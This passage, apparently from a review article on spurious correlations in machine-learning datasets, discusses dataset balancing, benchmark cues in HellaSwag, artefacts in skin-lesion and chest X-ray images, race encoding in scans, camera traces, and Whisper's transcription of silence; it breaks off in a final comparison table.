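In the original set, the two digits together determine the label, though neither predicts it alone. In the full set, each pair of digits appears once with each label, so the pair doesn't predict the label either, and XOR can no longer be learned from the set. The four phrases have the same structure, with "not" and "bad" in place of the 1s. Balancing their pairs would require a negative phrase that contains "very good", and a similar counterpart with the opposite label for each of the other three.

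A model that pays attention to the asterisk could still find a rule in the full table, since the asterisk reverses the answer just as "not" does. Balancing the pairs has moved the signal into groups of three. Schwartz and Stanovsky's general argument closes this gap. Let n be the length of the longest text in the dataset. A whole text is itself a combination of at most n words, so if every combination of up to n words is balanced,

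P(Y | X = x) = P(Y)

for every text x. The label is then independent of the input, and no model can do better than guessing. The argument assumes that nobody adds longer texts after balancing, which would create new combinations.

The proof applies to any dataset and any model, but it concerns the extreme case in which developers balance everything. There may be a point between balancing single words and balancing whole texts at which the misleading combinations are gone and enough useful ones remain. Schwartz and Stanovsky leave open whether such a point exists and whether an algorithm could find it.

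Developers also don't have to treat all combinations alike. Someone preparing photographs of moles can balance frames, both overall and within each hospital, while leaving the pigment pattern as predictive as it was. The proof doesn't rule out such selective balancing, but the work and knowledge it requires make it difficult. A vocabulary of 28,000 words has about 392 million possible pairs, and developers have to decide which of them may predict the label.

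### Harder datasets and larger models

Schwartz and Stanovsky also argue from the history of filtered datasets. Developers would publish a test that the models of the day found difficult, larger models would nearly solve it within a year or two, and developers would filter the next dataset more aggressively. The table gives their figures, as percentages:

| Dataset | Score at release | Later score |
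|---|---|---|
| SWAG | 59 | 86 |
| ReCoRD | 47 | 94 |
| DROP | 47 | 88 |
| HellaSwag | 47 | 93 |
| αNLI | 69 | 92 |
| WinoGrande | 79 | 90 |

The task in SWAG is to choose the most plausible continuation of a short description, and people score about 88%. After the language model BERT reached 86%, *HellaSwag* (2019) introduced a harder version and concluded that benchmarks of this kind "cannot be static".

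Schwartz and Stanovsky believe that the larger models succeeded by finding ever subtler spurious correlations. The scores alone don't prove this, because they would also have risen if the models had become better at the real task.

Chizhov, Changalidis and colleagues (2025) provide more direct evidence in *Who Benchmarks the Benchmarks?*. They deleted the descriptions from HellaSwag, so the models had to choose between four endings without seeing what came before. About 68% of the models' choices stayed the same, and every model scored well above the 25% expected from guessing. The filtering had therefore left many cues in place. Qwen 2.5 with 32 billion parameters answered 60% of the questions correctly both with and without the description. It answered another 24% correctly only with the description, so it was using the context for some questions.

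Many of the remaining cues are crude. An early GPT model wrote the wrong endings, while the right ones came from existing texts. Chizhov and colleagues found utterly implausible wrong endings in 85% of the questions, and grammar or spelling errors in 69% of the sets of wrong endings but only 24% of the right endings. The right ending was also often longer. A filter tuned to the weaknesses of 2019 models had missed these cues. This one dataset shows how badly a filter can fail, but it does not show that failure is inevitable, because more careful writing could have avoided many of the faults.

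### Default assumptions that carry knowledge

Schwartz and Stanovsky would not want full balance even if it were achievable. Speakers leave most of what they mean unsaid, so listeners must fill the gaps with assumptions that are usually right. Someone asking for the name of the US president normally means the current one, so that is a sensible default unless the conversation is about, say, 2019 or the first season of *The West Wing*.

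Fully balancing a dataset would also keep a model from learning some common-sense knowledge. People are usually happy to receive a gift, although a particular gift may disappoint. If the dataset paired gifts with happiness and unhappiness equally often, a model could not learn which reaction is more likely when the text doesn't state one. Schwartz and Stanovsky think a model should learn such defaults and also learn when the context overrides them.

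They consider the reply that a dataset could balance the bare statement that Joe Biden is president but keep the statement that he was president in 2022, which would preserve the knowledge along with its context. They answer that the context is usually missing from the text. They also admit that defaults can mislead. For example, people often think Istanbul is the capital of Turkey, probably because large commercial cities are so often capitals.

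They make an exception for social bias. Text associates some professions with men and others with women, and a model that relies on these associations when it is uncertain can harm people. In this case they do not consider balancing undesirable, although they still expect it to be incomplete.

The argument about defaults is convincing for language, where the same correlation can be both useful knowledge and a source of errors. It is much less convincing as an objection to removing artefacts from medical images, because a model loses no knowledge of melanoma if frames stop predicting it.

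Schwartz and Stanovsky recommend adding examples of negation, sarcasm and other contexts that reverse a word's usual meaning, instead of balancing datasets further. They also want models to be able to decline to answer. When they gave a sentiment classifier the sentence "To my great surprise, the movie turned out different than what I thought", it answered "positive" with 99.99% confidence, though the surprise could have been pleasant or unpleasant. A classifier with only two possible answers can't abstain, even when the only cue is a word like "great".

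### Which correlations do harm

Under the single-word standard, all correlations between words and labels are equally spurious. Eisenstein (2022), in *Informativeness and Invariance*, argues that these correlations differ in how much harm they can do, and explains why with invented restaurant reviews. Every review has three parts: a food ("the pizza"), a verb phrase ("was" or "wasn't") and a description ("delicious" or "disappointing"). The sentiment depends only on the verb phrase and the description.

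Suppose that the reviewers happen to like pizza and dislike sushi. Eisenstein describes the strength of this preference by a number α between −1 and 1:

P(pizza, positive) = P(sushi, negative) = (1 + α) / 4

P(pizza, negative) = P(sushi, positive) = (1 − α) / 4

If α is 0.6, the first two probabilities are 0.4 and the others are 0.1, so 80% of the pizza reviews are positive. Yet changing "pizza" to "sushi" in a review never changes its sentiment. In a town where people prefer sushi, α would be negative, and a model that had learned to treat "pizza" as a sign of positive sentiment would make many mistakes there.

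"Delicious" also predicts a positive review, but it is part of what makes the review positive, so replacing it with "disappointing" reverses the sentiment. According to Eisenstein, a correlation with such a direct cause does damage only if the words themselves change meaning, which is a much more extreme and less likely change than a shift in people's tastes in food.

Balancing the foods is therefore reasonable. Balancing all the words would require a very strange set of reviews, in which half of the positive ones said something like "wasn't disappointing" and half of the negative ones something like "wasn't delicious". Each additional grammar rule would add more such requirements, so Eisenstein expects full single-word balance to be extremely rare in real language. Even perfect balance would not make the words irrelevant, because replacing "delicious" would still reverse the sentiment even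 though the word alone would not predict it.

Eisenstein concludes that the statistics of a dataset can't identify the harmful correlations, and that doing so requires knowledge of the task. A developer working with film reviews, for instance, can state in advance that the names of the actors should not affect the sentiment. Such knowledge is harder to supply for a word like "not". It affects the meaning of a sentence, so its correlation with the label has a cause, but a model that labels every sentence containing it as a contradiction is still using a shortcut. *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* (2022) separates such words from irrelevant ones like "pizza", because the label does depend on them, and argues that words like "not" are the more common kind in language tasks.

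### Spurious for one purpose and useful for another

If identifying a spurious correlation requires knowledge of the task, the same correlation may be spurious in one task and legitimate in another. *The Pragmatic Frames of Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning* (Bell and Wang, 2024) gives the example of tides and the brightness of the night, which are correlated because both depend on the moon. Lighting up the beach would not change the tides, so the correlation is spurious in the statistical sense. But it is also stable, and a model could use it to predict the tides fairly well.

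Bell and Wang reviewed 287 papers on the subject and found four main reasons for calling a correlation spurious: it would not hold in new data (44% of papers), it was irrelevant to the task (36%), it could cause social or ethical harm (28%), or a person would not use it (18%). Some papers gave several reasons. Only 4% relied on the term's statistical meaning, which is about causation.

These criteria can conflict, and each leaves a choice to the researcher. A correlation that holds in another city may fail on another continent, so the researcher has to decide how widely it must hold. Bell and Wang point out that no model can work under all possible conditions. If a correlation had to hold everywhere, every correlation would count as spurious, because we can always imagine a dataset in which it fails.

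This argument rules out a dataset that is clean for every purpose, however much work goes into it. It does not stop a developer from cleaning a dataset for one purpose. A hospital that wants a classifier for moles photographed with its own equipment can specify which features should matter. Anders and colleagues likewise say that the distinction between an artefact and a harmless feature depends on expectations and expert knowledge.

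### Cues that cannot be separated from the object

A cue can't always be removed, even when it is known to be spurious. Mikołajczyk-Bareła and colleagues give the example of a job application. Deleting the applicant's gender is easy, but hobbies and choice of adjectives may still reveal it, and deleting those as well would leave little to judge. Removal can leave traces in photographs too, as with the coloured patches.

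Balancing can also run into this problem, even though it leaves the inputs unchanged. Schrouff and colleagues showed this by again putting coloured noise on handwritten digits, with the colour now depending on both the label and a second factor unrelated to the digit. One colour appeared if either was 1, and the other appeared only if both were 0. The second colour therefore always meant label 0, even after balancing had made the label and the second factor independent of each other. The network's worst-group accuracy was zero when tested on digits whose colour no longer depended on the label.

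Chest X-rays provide a realistic example. In *When More is Less*, Compton, Zhang and colleagues (2023) combined four public collections: MIMIC, CheXpert, NIH and PadChest. They cut an 8-by-8-pixel square from the centre of each image and trained a network to identify which collection it came from. The network distinguished images in MIMIC or CheXpert from those in NIH or PadChest with 99.6% accuracy. It identified the exact collection 73% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. Because the cue is detectable in such a small patch from the middle of the chest, it has no outline that could be masked.

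Networks trained only to detect disease had picked up the same information. A linear classifier could identify the hospital almost perfectly from their internal representations, even for hospitals not in the training data. The same representations gave only 70% to 80% accuracy on the disease itself.

The colour experiment proves that inseparable cues can exist, and the X-rays show that they occur in practice. Neither result applies to a ruler at the edge of a photograph, so the argument is weak for many of the artefacts that people have tried to remove.

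### What partial balancing achieves

None of the four arguments shows that incomplete balancing is useless. Schwartz and Stanovsky acknowledge that balancing can reduce some spurious correlations and help models generalise. They object to relying on it to remove every spurious correlation.

Gardner and colleagues provide some evidence for its benefits. An earlier project had selected the SNLI examples that were ambiguous for a model during training, and models trained on these generalised better than models trained on the full set. Gardner and colleagues found that far fewer words predicted the label in the ambiguous examples than in a random sample of the same size. Both weak and strong correlations were reduced.

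They also examined datasets in which people had made small edits to existing texts and relabelled them. Under simplifying assumptions, they proved that such edits remove single-word correlations if they change the label about half the time. In a set of yes-or-no questions, edits typically changed the label 43% of the time, and almost no word in the edited questions predicted the answer. In a set of film reviews, every edit reversed the label, and the edited reviews had as many correlations as the originals, because reversing the label also reverses the correlation of each unedited word. Pooling the original and edited reviews should cancel these correlations, because every unedited word would then appear once with each label.

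More recent work on choosing examples is also encouraging. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* reports that ordinary training on a well-chosen subset, sometimes only 10% of the original data, outperformed leading methods for reducing bias. The choice of selection score matters, because the paper also found that many popular scores depend largely on the spurious features.

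Schrouff and colleagues tested balancing on photographs from CelebA, where the task was to detect blond hair. About half of the women are blond, but only 7% of the men. Balancing raised worst-group accuracy from 31.4% to 67.4%, and starting from a network pretrained on ImageNet raised it further, to 72.6%. This was still considerably below the average accuracy of 87.4%, and further tests suggested that another, unidentified confounder was responsible for the gap.

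The X-ray study by Compton and colleagues is the most detailed on when balancing helps. They trained one network on images from one hospital and another on images from two hospitals, then tested both networks on both hospitals. Four collections and nine labels gave 108 such comparisons. Adding the second hospital's images lowered worst-group accuracy in 47 of them (43%), although it made the training data more like the test data.

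The likely cause is a new spurious correlation. Pneumonia appears in 6.8% of the MIMIC images but only 1.3% of the NIH images, so in the combined set the hospital helps predict the disease. A network that uses this shortcut should improve on sick patients at MIMIC and healthy ones at NIH, and get worse on the other two groups. Compton and colleagues saw this pattern in 37 of the 47 cases.

They then balanced the data by dropping healthy patients from the hospital with the lower disease rate until the two rates matched. This improved worst-group accuracy in 45 of the 47 cases where adding data had done harm. In 33 of those 45, training on the balanced data from both hospitals also outperformed training on the single hospital's data. In the other 12, it would have been better not to add the second hospital.

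In the remaining 61 comparisons, the additional data had improved performance. Balancing lowered worst-group accuracy in 26 of these (43%), probably because it discarded so much data. For example, matching the pneumonia rate of NIH to that of MIMIC would mean discarding about four-fifths of the NIH images. When the researchers kept the size of the training set fixed, worst-group accuracy fell in 16% of cases, down from 27%.

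Some of the benefit may also arise simply because dropping healthy patients makes the disease more common in the training set, which encourages a network to diagnose it more often. Worst-group accuracy was very low at first, with a median of 16% for pneumonia, and a network that misses most of the rare sick patients would improve by diagnosing the disease more often, even if it still used the hospital as a cue.

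Balancing helped most when the two hospitals had very different rates of disease. It helped least reliably with atelectasis, a partial collapse of the lung. Compton and colleagues link this to a theoretical result that equal disease rates are not always enough, because the hospital and the disease can still be related among images that look alike. They tested only dropping images, not reweighting them.

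## Does removing an artefact remove its information?

Supporters of removal assume that erasing a visible object, such as a ruler, from a photograph also removes the misleading information. Critics reply that traces of the equipment, the clinic and the patient are spread throughout the picture, so a model can recover the information from what is left.

The evidence mixes two claims. One is that information is *present*, meaning some model could extract it from the image. The other is that a particular model *relies* on it, meaning its predictions would change if the information did. An experimenter can show presence by training a new network to predict the cue, but has to alter the cue and see how the original model responds to show reliance.

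Most of these experiments report the *AUC* (area under the curve), which is the probability that a model gives a higher score to a random positive case than to a random negative one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.

### Diagnosing melanoma with the lesion hidden

Bissoto, Fornaciali and colleagues (2019), in *(De)Constructing Bias on Skin Lesion Datasets*, hid the lesions step by step in 2,594 ISIC images and 872 images from a teaching atlas. First they blackened each lesion, which left its outline. Then they covered it with a black rectangle, which left its approximate size. Finally they enlarged every rectangle to at least 250 by 250 pixels, about 70% of the picture. At each step they trained a new network on the altered images and tested it on images altered the same way.

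In a follow-up, Bissoto, Valle and Avila (2020), in *Debiasing Skin Lesion Datasets and Models?*, repeated the steps after also replacing everything around the lesion with the average of all the training images. The table gives the AUC for both studies:

| What was hidden | ISIC, real surroundings | ISIC, average surroundings | Atlas, real surroundings | Atlas, average surroundings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
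| Nothing | 0.863 | 0.815 | 0.835 | 0.771 |
| Lesion, outline visible | 0.773 | 0.727 | 0.723 | 0.690 |
| Lesion and outline | 0.771 | 0.670 | 0.713 | 0.672 |
| At least 70% of the picture | 0.711 | 0.598 | 0.715 | 0.641 |

All the networks were trained on ISIC images, so the atlas columns show their performance on another source. The networks given the real surroundings still scored above 0.67 with 70% of the picture hidden. 157 German dermatologists had scored 0.67 on complete photographs, but the comparison is loose because they judged different images with a different mix of diagnoses. As a check, the researchers trained a network on entirely black images, and it scored 0.50.

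The rectangle itself explains part of the result. When the surroundings were the same in every image and only the rectangle's position and size varied, the AUC was still 0.598 on ISIC and 0.641 on the atlas. The rectangle could account for nearly half of the advantage over guessing on ISIC and about two-thirds on the atlas. Some of this information is medically genuine, since melanomas tend to be larger than harmless moles and the largest lesions needed rectangles wider than 250 pixels. The rest of the advantage presumably came from the skin and the artefacts around the lesion.

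These scores show that information about the diagnosis is present outside the lesion, but not that an ordinary classifier relies on it, because every network that scored well without the lesion had also been trained without it.

### Seven artefacts and a trap

The 2020 study also looked for the source of the information. The researchers examined all 3,466 images by hand and recorded seven kinds of artefact. They then trained a separate network to detect each kind, first in complete ISIC images and then with 90% of the pixels hidden. Bissoto and colleagues reported these correlations with malignancy, on a scale from −1 to 1, and detection scores:

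| Artefact | Correlation with malignancy | Detection AUC, complete image | Detection AUC, 90% hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dark corners | 0.08 | 0.956 | 0.807 |
| Hair | −0.08 | 0.940 | 0.793 |
| Edge of the contact gel | −0.10 | 0.934 | 0.796 |
| Gel bubbles | 0.01 | 0.853 | 0.713 |
| Rulers | 0.10 | 0.982 | 0.881 |
| Ink | −0.07 | 0.978 | 0.814 |
| Coloured patches | −0.13 | 0.982 | 0.979 |

No single artefact predicted the diagnosis well. The researchers suggest that networks may combine several weak cues or, as they think more likely, rely mainly on differences in equipment or procedure that are too subtle for people to notice. Either explanation would limit what a developer can achieve by erasing rulers and patches.

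The detection scores are weaker evidence against removal than they may seem, because the researchers hid most of each image but did not erase the artefacts. Patches and dark corners usually lie near the edge, so they can remain visible. A more direct test would be to erase an artefact and then train a second network to identify which images had contained it.

To test for reliance on artefacts, they built *trap sets*, dividing the images so that most artefacts correlated with one diagnosis in training and the opposite one in testing. The correlation between rulers and malignancy, for example, was 0.41 in the training set and −0.67 in the test set. A network that ignored artefacts would do equally well on both.

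They compared ordinary training with two remedies. One was the average background. The other, Learning Not to Learn, changes the training procedure: extra classifiers try to detect the artefacts from the network's internal representation, and training adjusts the representation to make them fail. These are the AUCs for ResNet-18, a small convolutional network:

| Training | Trap test | Atlas, dermoscopic images | Atlas, ordinary photographs |
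|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.447 | 0.722 | 0.658 |
| Average background | 0.624 | 0.705 | not tested |
| Learning Not to Learn | 0.514 | 0.760 | 0.682 |

The ordinary network did worse than guessing on the trap test, so it must have relied on the artefacts. Erasing the background helped most, but the score remained low. Bissoto and colleagues point out that hair, bubbles and rulers often lie across the lesion, so changing the background cannot remove them. They concluded that debiasing methods were "not ready to solve the bias issue for skin-lesion models".

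That conclusion was fair for the two remedies in 2020, but it applies less clearly to careful removal of one artefact. A year later, Nauta and colleagues replaced coloured patches with generated skin, which reduced their classifier's reliance on patches but did not end it. The trap sets also exaggerate the correlations, so a network trained on them may rely on artefacts that it would mostly ignore in the original collection.

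The researchers found some evidence of this when they checked which images each network treated as similar. A network trained on complete images grouped images with oval shapes together, whether the shapes came from dark corners, bubbles or large lesions. Networks trained with the lesion covered were much more sensitive to its size and position, and in some versions to dark corners and hair. Hiding the lesion thus encouraged the reliance on these cues that the experiment was meant to reveal. In their presentation of the study, Bissoto and colleagues concluded that ordinary models were biased, but less than people had thought.

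### Chest X-rays without the lungs

In *Mask of truth*, Sourget, Hestbek-Møller and colleagues (2024) came closer to testing an ordinary model. They used 93,203 chest X-rays from PadChest and studied five conditions, including pneumonia and effusion (fluid around the lungs). They trained networks on complete images, on images with the lungs hidden, and on images showing only the lungs, then tested each network on every version.

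Networks trained and tested on X-rays with the lungs hidden still detected disease surprisingly well. Even when a rectangle hid the whole lung area, the lowest AUC was 0.74, for pneumonia. A simple model that used only the patient's birth year and sex and the direction of the X-ray beam scored 0.60 for pneumonia. A radiology resident who examined images with the lungs hidden found only 2 of 35 cases of disease, and one of those was an enlarged heart, which was still visible.

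The networks trained on complete images provide better evidence about reliance. For all five conditions, they did better on images without lungs than on images with only the lungs, where some scores were no better than guessing, so they must have used information outside the lungs. That information was not necessarily spurious, since an enlarged heart and fluid beside the lung also lie partly outside the lung outline. When the researchers kept a full rectangle around the lungs, the scores rose considerably. The pneumonia results are harder to explain this way, and the AUC for pneumonia stayed above 0.5 until the mask covered the whole image.

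The researchers expected networks trained on images with the lungs removed to fail on another collection, because shortcuts are often specific to one dataset. On images from the NIH collection, these networks scored 0.51 to 0.63, compared with 0.56 to 0.72 for networks trained on complete images. But the NIH test images were complete, and the networks trained without lungs had not been trained on any complete images, which may explain some of the failure.

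Hiding the relevant region can leave an image with little or no useful information. The same team tried to detect glaucoma, an eye disease, in 1,345 photographs of the retina. Doctors diagnose it from the optic disc, where the optic nerve leaves the eye. Networks trained and tested with the disc hidden scored 0.58 or 0.44, depending on the shape of the mask, while a network given only the disc scored 0.78.

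However, the network given only the disc also relied on a shortcut, the size of the visible area. Slightly enlarging that area in the glaucoma images raised the network's AUC to 1.0, although disc size alone is not a sign of glaucoma. Erasing everything outside an object therefore does not remove misleading cues within it.

### Proxies and "fairness through blindness"

A *proxy* is a cue that can stand in for another because the two tend to occur together. Proxies undermine "fairness through blindness", the idea that a model cannot discriminate by a characteristic such as gender if developers delete it from the data. Mikołajczyk-Bareła and colleagues noted that deleting gender from a job application leaves hobbies and adjectives, which can act as proxies for it.

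Suppose an employer received equal numbers of applications from men and women, and hired 60% of the men and 40% of the women. 30% of the men and 10% of the women mentioned football, which had no effect on the decision. Men then make up 75% of the applicants who mentioned football, so the employer hired 55% of the applicants who mentioned it and 49% of those who didn't. A model trained on these decisions without the gender column could still learn to favour applicants who mention football. The gap for football is about 6 points, compared with 20 between men and women, but a CV contains many such hints, and a model can combine them.

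If the employer had hired men and women at the same rate, football would be just as good a proxy for gender, but it would not help to predict who was hired. A proxy for a characteristic helps the model only if that characteristic helps to predict the label.

### Predicting race from X-rays

Medical images can contain proxies that nobody can see. Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022) trained networks to predict patients' self-reported race from scans, which radiologists generally cannot do (*AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*). The AUC on X-rays was between 0.91 and 0.99, including on data from other hospitals. Obvious proxies did not explain this. Body-mass index alone gave an AUC of 0.55, and age, sex, disease and body build combined gave only 0.65.

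The researchers then tried to destroy the information:

- They removed fine detail with one filter and broad shapes with another. Networks still predicted race from images without broad shapes, even when the radiologists on the team could not tell that these were X-rays.
- They shrank the images. The AUC stayed above 0.95 at 160 by 160 pixels, and predictions were better than chance even at 4 by 4.
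- They cut the images into nine parts. In most cases, one part was enough to predict race almost as well as the whole image.

Gichoya and colleagues concluded that removing racial information from medical images might be impossible. Burns, Zaiman and colleagues (2023), in *Ability of artificial intelligence to identify self-reported race in chest x-ray*, investigated whether pixel brightness carried the information without any anatomical structure. Sutariya and Petersen (2026), in *The Impact of Preprocessing Methods on Racial Encoding and Model Robustness*, report that counts of the pixels in each shade of grey were enough to identify race. They add that later research traced much of the ability to predict race to recording conditions, such as the patient's position. Hospitals can standardise some of these conditions, so the information may be easier to reduce when the image is recorded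 than afterwards.

All these networks had learned to predict race, so the results show that the images contain information about race, but not that disease classifiers use it. In *Reading Race*, an early version of the study, Banerjee, Bhimireddy and colleagues (2021) tried to show that they do. They trained a network to detect disease, froze it, and replaced its final layer with a new one trained to predict race. The new layer identified Black patients with an AUC of 0.86, and they concluded that disease models were likely to learn racial cues and use them in their decisions.

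Glocker, Jones and colleagues (2021), in *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in image-based models for disease detection*, showed that this test cannot support that conclusion. They ran it on four networks, using X-rays from the CheXpert collection:

| What the frozen network had learned | AUC for race, across three groups |
|---|---|
| Disease, from all patients | 0.78–0.80 |
| Disease, from White patients only | 0.77–0.79 |
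| Everyday photographs (ImageNet) | 0.77–0.79 |
| Nothing (random parameters) | 0.67–0.75 |

A network trained on everyday photographs can't have learned to use race in diagnosis, yet a new final layer trained to predict race from its features was as accurate as one trained on the features of the disease networks. The new layer learns its own way of combining the features, which may be unrelated to how a disease network's original final layer combined them.

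Glocker and colleagues next examined whether the features that separated patients by race also separated sick patients from healthy ones. They found no strong evidence that the disease models used race, although their method could have missed weak effects. One disparity remained after they matched the groups for age and disease rates: the models were worse at detecting effusion in Black patients.

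*The Limits of Fair Medical Imaging AI In The Wild* (2023) compared many models and found that those encoding demographic information more strongly tended to have larger gaps between groups in missed diagnoses. This is some evidence that the models used the information, but it is a correlation across models and could have another cause.

Sutariya and Petersen measured both presence and disparities after editing the images. They trained disease classifiers on MIMIC X-rays prepared in different ways, then tested them on CheXpert. The last column gives the average difference in diagnostic AUC between racial groups:

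| Preparation | AUC for race | AUC for disease | Difference between groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.623 | 0.742 | 0.078 |
| Everything outside the lungs masked | 0.566 | 0.696 | 0.079 |
| Cropped to a rectangle around the lungs | 0.593 | 0.738 | 0.068 |

Masking removed the most racial information but did not reduce the difference in performance between groups, and it made diagnosis worse. Cropping did better on CheXpert, but on MIMIC it left the AUC for race unchanged and slightly increased the difference between groups, from 0.033 to 0.035. Removing racial information therefore did not reliably make performance more equal.

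### Traces of the dataset and the camera

Networks can also recognise which dataset an image came from. Torralba and Efros introduced this task in 2011 as a test called "Name That Dataset". *What Are We Really Measuring?* (2026) describes how simple classifiers could do it using basic summaries of edges and layout. In *A Decade's Battle on Dataset Bias*, Liu and He (2024) repeated the test with three large and varied collections of web images. A modern network identified the right collection for 84.7% of new images, compared with 33% for guessing.

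This shows that the signature of a dataset is present, but not whether a network trained to recognise dogs or pneumonia would use it. A signature helps a network predict the label when the collections differ in how common each label is, as the hospitals did in the X-ray study by Compton and colleagues. Their finding that disease networks encode the hospital is open to Glocker's objection, but the pattern of errors they observed after adding a second hospital is better evidence that the networks relied on that information.

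In *idSCD*, Gobeajă, Hodoroagă and colleagues (2026) identified datasets from the models trained on them. For each keyword in a text dataset, they measured how closely the model's representation of the word aligned with the parameters for each label. In a controlled test, they compared a model trained on several datasets with one trained on all but one of them. The difference between the two models always matched the missing dataset. The models had evidently absorbed correlations specific to each dataset, including in the decision layer. But the method does not separate spurious correlations from genuine ones, or measure how many predictions depend on them.

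In *Invisible Shortcuts*, Stojnić, Ramos and colleagues (2026) tested separately whether information about the camera is present in a model and whether the model relies on it. They studied *vision encoders*, networks that turn images into lists of numbers for other programs to use. A simple classifier could use these numbers to predict the make of the camera, the exposure and the settings of JPEG compression, which shrinks image files and leaves faint traces in the pixels.

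One experiment measured an encoder's reliance on compression by classifying each test photograph according to the training photographs most similar to it. In one round, the test photograph had the same compression as the training photographs of its class, and all other classes were compressed differently. In another round, the other classes had the test photograph's compression instead. Any difference in accuracy between the rounds shows that compression affects which photographs the encoder represents as similar.

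They then controlled the correlation by assigning one of 22 compression settings to each ImageNet class and applying it to a chosen share of that class's training images, with random settings for the rest. When all the settings were random, the trained network's features revealed almost nothing about compression. As the share increased, the features revealed more about compression and the network relied more on that information. Strong correlations reduced accuracy on ordinary photographs.

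Real camera settings can have the same effect. In a large collection of captioned web images, pictures of football tend to be taken at longer focal lengths than pictures of plots of land. The researchers selected three sets of 6.4 million images, with stronger, typical and weaker links respectively between caption topics and camera settings. Encoders trained on the set with stronger links relied more on camera traces.

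Masking cannot remove a compression trace, but broad augmentation can weaken it. Adding blur, colour changes and greyscale conversion to training greatly reduced reliance on compression and camera settings. It also raised accuracy on a test set of sketches from 26.4% to 30.0%.

### When a surviving trace does harm

Supporters of removal can reply that a trace left in the data harms a model only if it correlates with the label and is easy to learn. The compression experiment supports the first condition, because the network encoded compression only when this helped to predict the class. Even in a network trained on the original ImageNet, the compression settings were easy to predict from the early layers but harder from the deeper ones, as the network had largely discarded information not needed to predict the class.

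Removal can also make a trace much less useful without destroying it. Suppose someone erases every frame from the hand-annotated ISIC sample, where the class ratio was 5.01, but faint traces remain. If a network used them to flag 70% of the images that had a frame, and wrongly flagged 30% of the others, it would flag 40.4% of the malignant images and 32.1% of the benign ones. The class ratio would fall to 1.26, and the signal would be harder to learn than a black ring.

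By this standard, the lesion-hiding experiments are the critics' strongest evidence. Those networks predicted the diagnosis, so the information they found outside the lesion does correlate with the label. Networks that predict race, the dataset or the camera show only that the trace can be learned. Developers could check a cleaned dataset in the same way, by hiding the object and training a network on what remains. A score near 0.5 would suggest that little usable information was left, provided the mask's size and position did not reveal the label.

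A trace of an artefact can cause problems even if it does not predict the label. Plumb and colleagues found that a network used the presence of people to recognise toothbrushes, although the two were uncorrelated in its training data. An unfamiliar cue can also cause errors. A network trained on images without dark corners classified almost every lesion as a melanoma when dark corners were present. If developers add data from another hospital, a harmless trace may start to predict the label, so a check on the original collection would no longer be enough.

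## Speech: taking noise out compared with putting noise in

In sound, inserting an artefact is easy and removing it is hard. If s is the speech and n is the background noise, a microphone records their sum at every instant:

y = s + n

Anyone with a sample of the noise can add it to another recording exactly, but software that removes it has to estimate which part of the mixture was speech.

Engineers express the balance between speech and noise as the *signal-to-noise ratio* (SNR), 10 log₁₀(P_s / P_n), where P_s and P_n are their average powers. At 20 decibels (dB) the speech is 100 times as powerful as the noise, at 10 dB it is ten times as powerful, and at 0 dB the two are equal.

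### Noise in the training of speech recognisers

Developers add noise to a speech recogniser's training data mainly so that it can transcribe speech recorded in places such as kitchens or near traffic. *Rethinking Evaluation in ASR* (2020) describes a typical recipe. With probability 0.4, the program adds a random clip from AudioSet, a large collection of everyday sounds, at a signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) between 0 and 40 dB. With probability 0.2, it adds the echo of a real or simulated room. Many developers also speed recordings up or slow them down slightly.

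In *SpecAugment*, Park, Chan and colleagues (2019) instead altered the spectrogram, a picture of the sound with time along one axis and frequency along the other. Their basic setting for LibriSpeech, a collection of read speech, shifts part of the picture along the time axis and blanks out up to 27 of the 80 frequency channels and up to 100 time steps. They wanted the recogniser to tolerate changes in timing and the loss of some frequencies or short stretches of speech.

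The *word error rate* is the number of wrong, missing and extra words divided by the number of words in the correct transcript. On the harder LibriSpeech test, the same network's rate fell from 13.4% to 10.0%, and to 9.2% with two masks of each type. Most of the benefit came from the masks. The rate rose to 11.0% without frequency masks and 10.9% without time masks, but only to 10.1% without the time shift. The networks also stopped overfitting, so larger networks and longer training improved results further.

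Both techniques can make a recogniser's output depend less on recording conditions. Suppose most of the medical dictation in a training set came from one humming microphone. A recogniser could learn to favour medical words whenever it detected the hum. Adding hums to recordings at random, whatever their text, would make the hum a weaker clue. Masking the hum's frequencies would hide it in some training examples, but would also hide speech, and the correlation would remain wherever the hum was still audible. Park and colleagues measured recognition errors rather than shortcuts, so their results don't show how often this happens.

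Developers still combine these methods. *NIM4-ASR* (2026) uses speed changes and SpecAugment in training, and adds babble, vehicle noise or music at about 10 dB to 20% of the clean samples. It first pads those samples with up to a second of silence at each end, so that the recogniser also learns from noise without speech.

### Text invented over silence

That last step addresses a well-known fault in Whisper, a widely used speech recogniser from OpenAI, which often writes phrases such as "thank you for watching" when nobody is speaking. Zolkepli (2026), in *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination*, found that Whisper large-v3 wrote words for 61.9% of 42 clips of quiet room noise and 89.9% of 1,168 clips of other non-speech sounds. The rate depends on the sounds and on what counts as text. *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (2026) cites 40.3% for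 the same version on another set.

Developers can work around the fault without retraining. In *Investigation of Whisper ASR Hallucinations Induced by Non-Speech Audio* (2025), Barański, Jasiński and colleagues compiled a list of frequently hallucinated phrases and deleted them from transcripts, which reduced the word error rate. But people sometimes say these phrases, so this method can also delete real speech. Developers can also use a voice detector to block audio without speech. *Calm-Whisper* (2025) reports that one popular detector classified only 61% of clips correctly on a set of environmental sounds, so much of the noise would still reach the recogniser.

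Many developers train smaller recognisers on Whisper's transcripts after filtering out those that look invented. Zolkepli argues that this hides the fault instead of correcting it, because the new model gets almost no examples of silence with an empty transcript. Removing coloured patches from skin images left a similar gap in the training data. However, Zolkepli did not test a recogniser trained on filtered transcripts. *Calm-Whisper* cites a study in which one such recogniser, Distil-Whisper, invented less text than Whisper on long recordings.

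The opposite approach is to add non-speech audio with empty transcripts. A Malay version of Whisper trained partly on such audio rarely writes over noise, but it also leaves out much real speech. Zolkepli therefore collected phrases that Whisper tends to invent and used synthetic voices to speak them. The new training set contained both non-speech audio with empty transcripts and spoken phrases with the correct text. This table compares four models:

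| Model | Words written over real audio without speech | Spoken phrases recovered | English word error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper large-v3 | 99.9% | 69.8% | 3.5% |
| Malay version | 8.5% | 41.1% | 10.6% |
| Large-v3 retrained without the spoken phrases | 15.0% | 51.1% | 4.1% |
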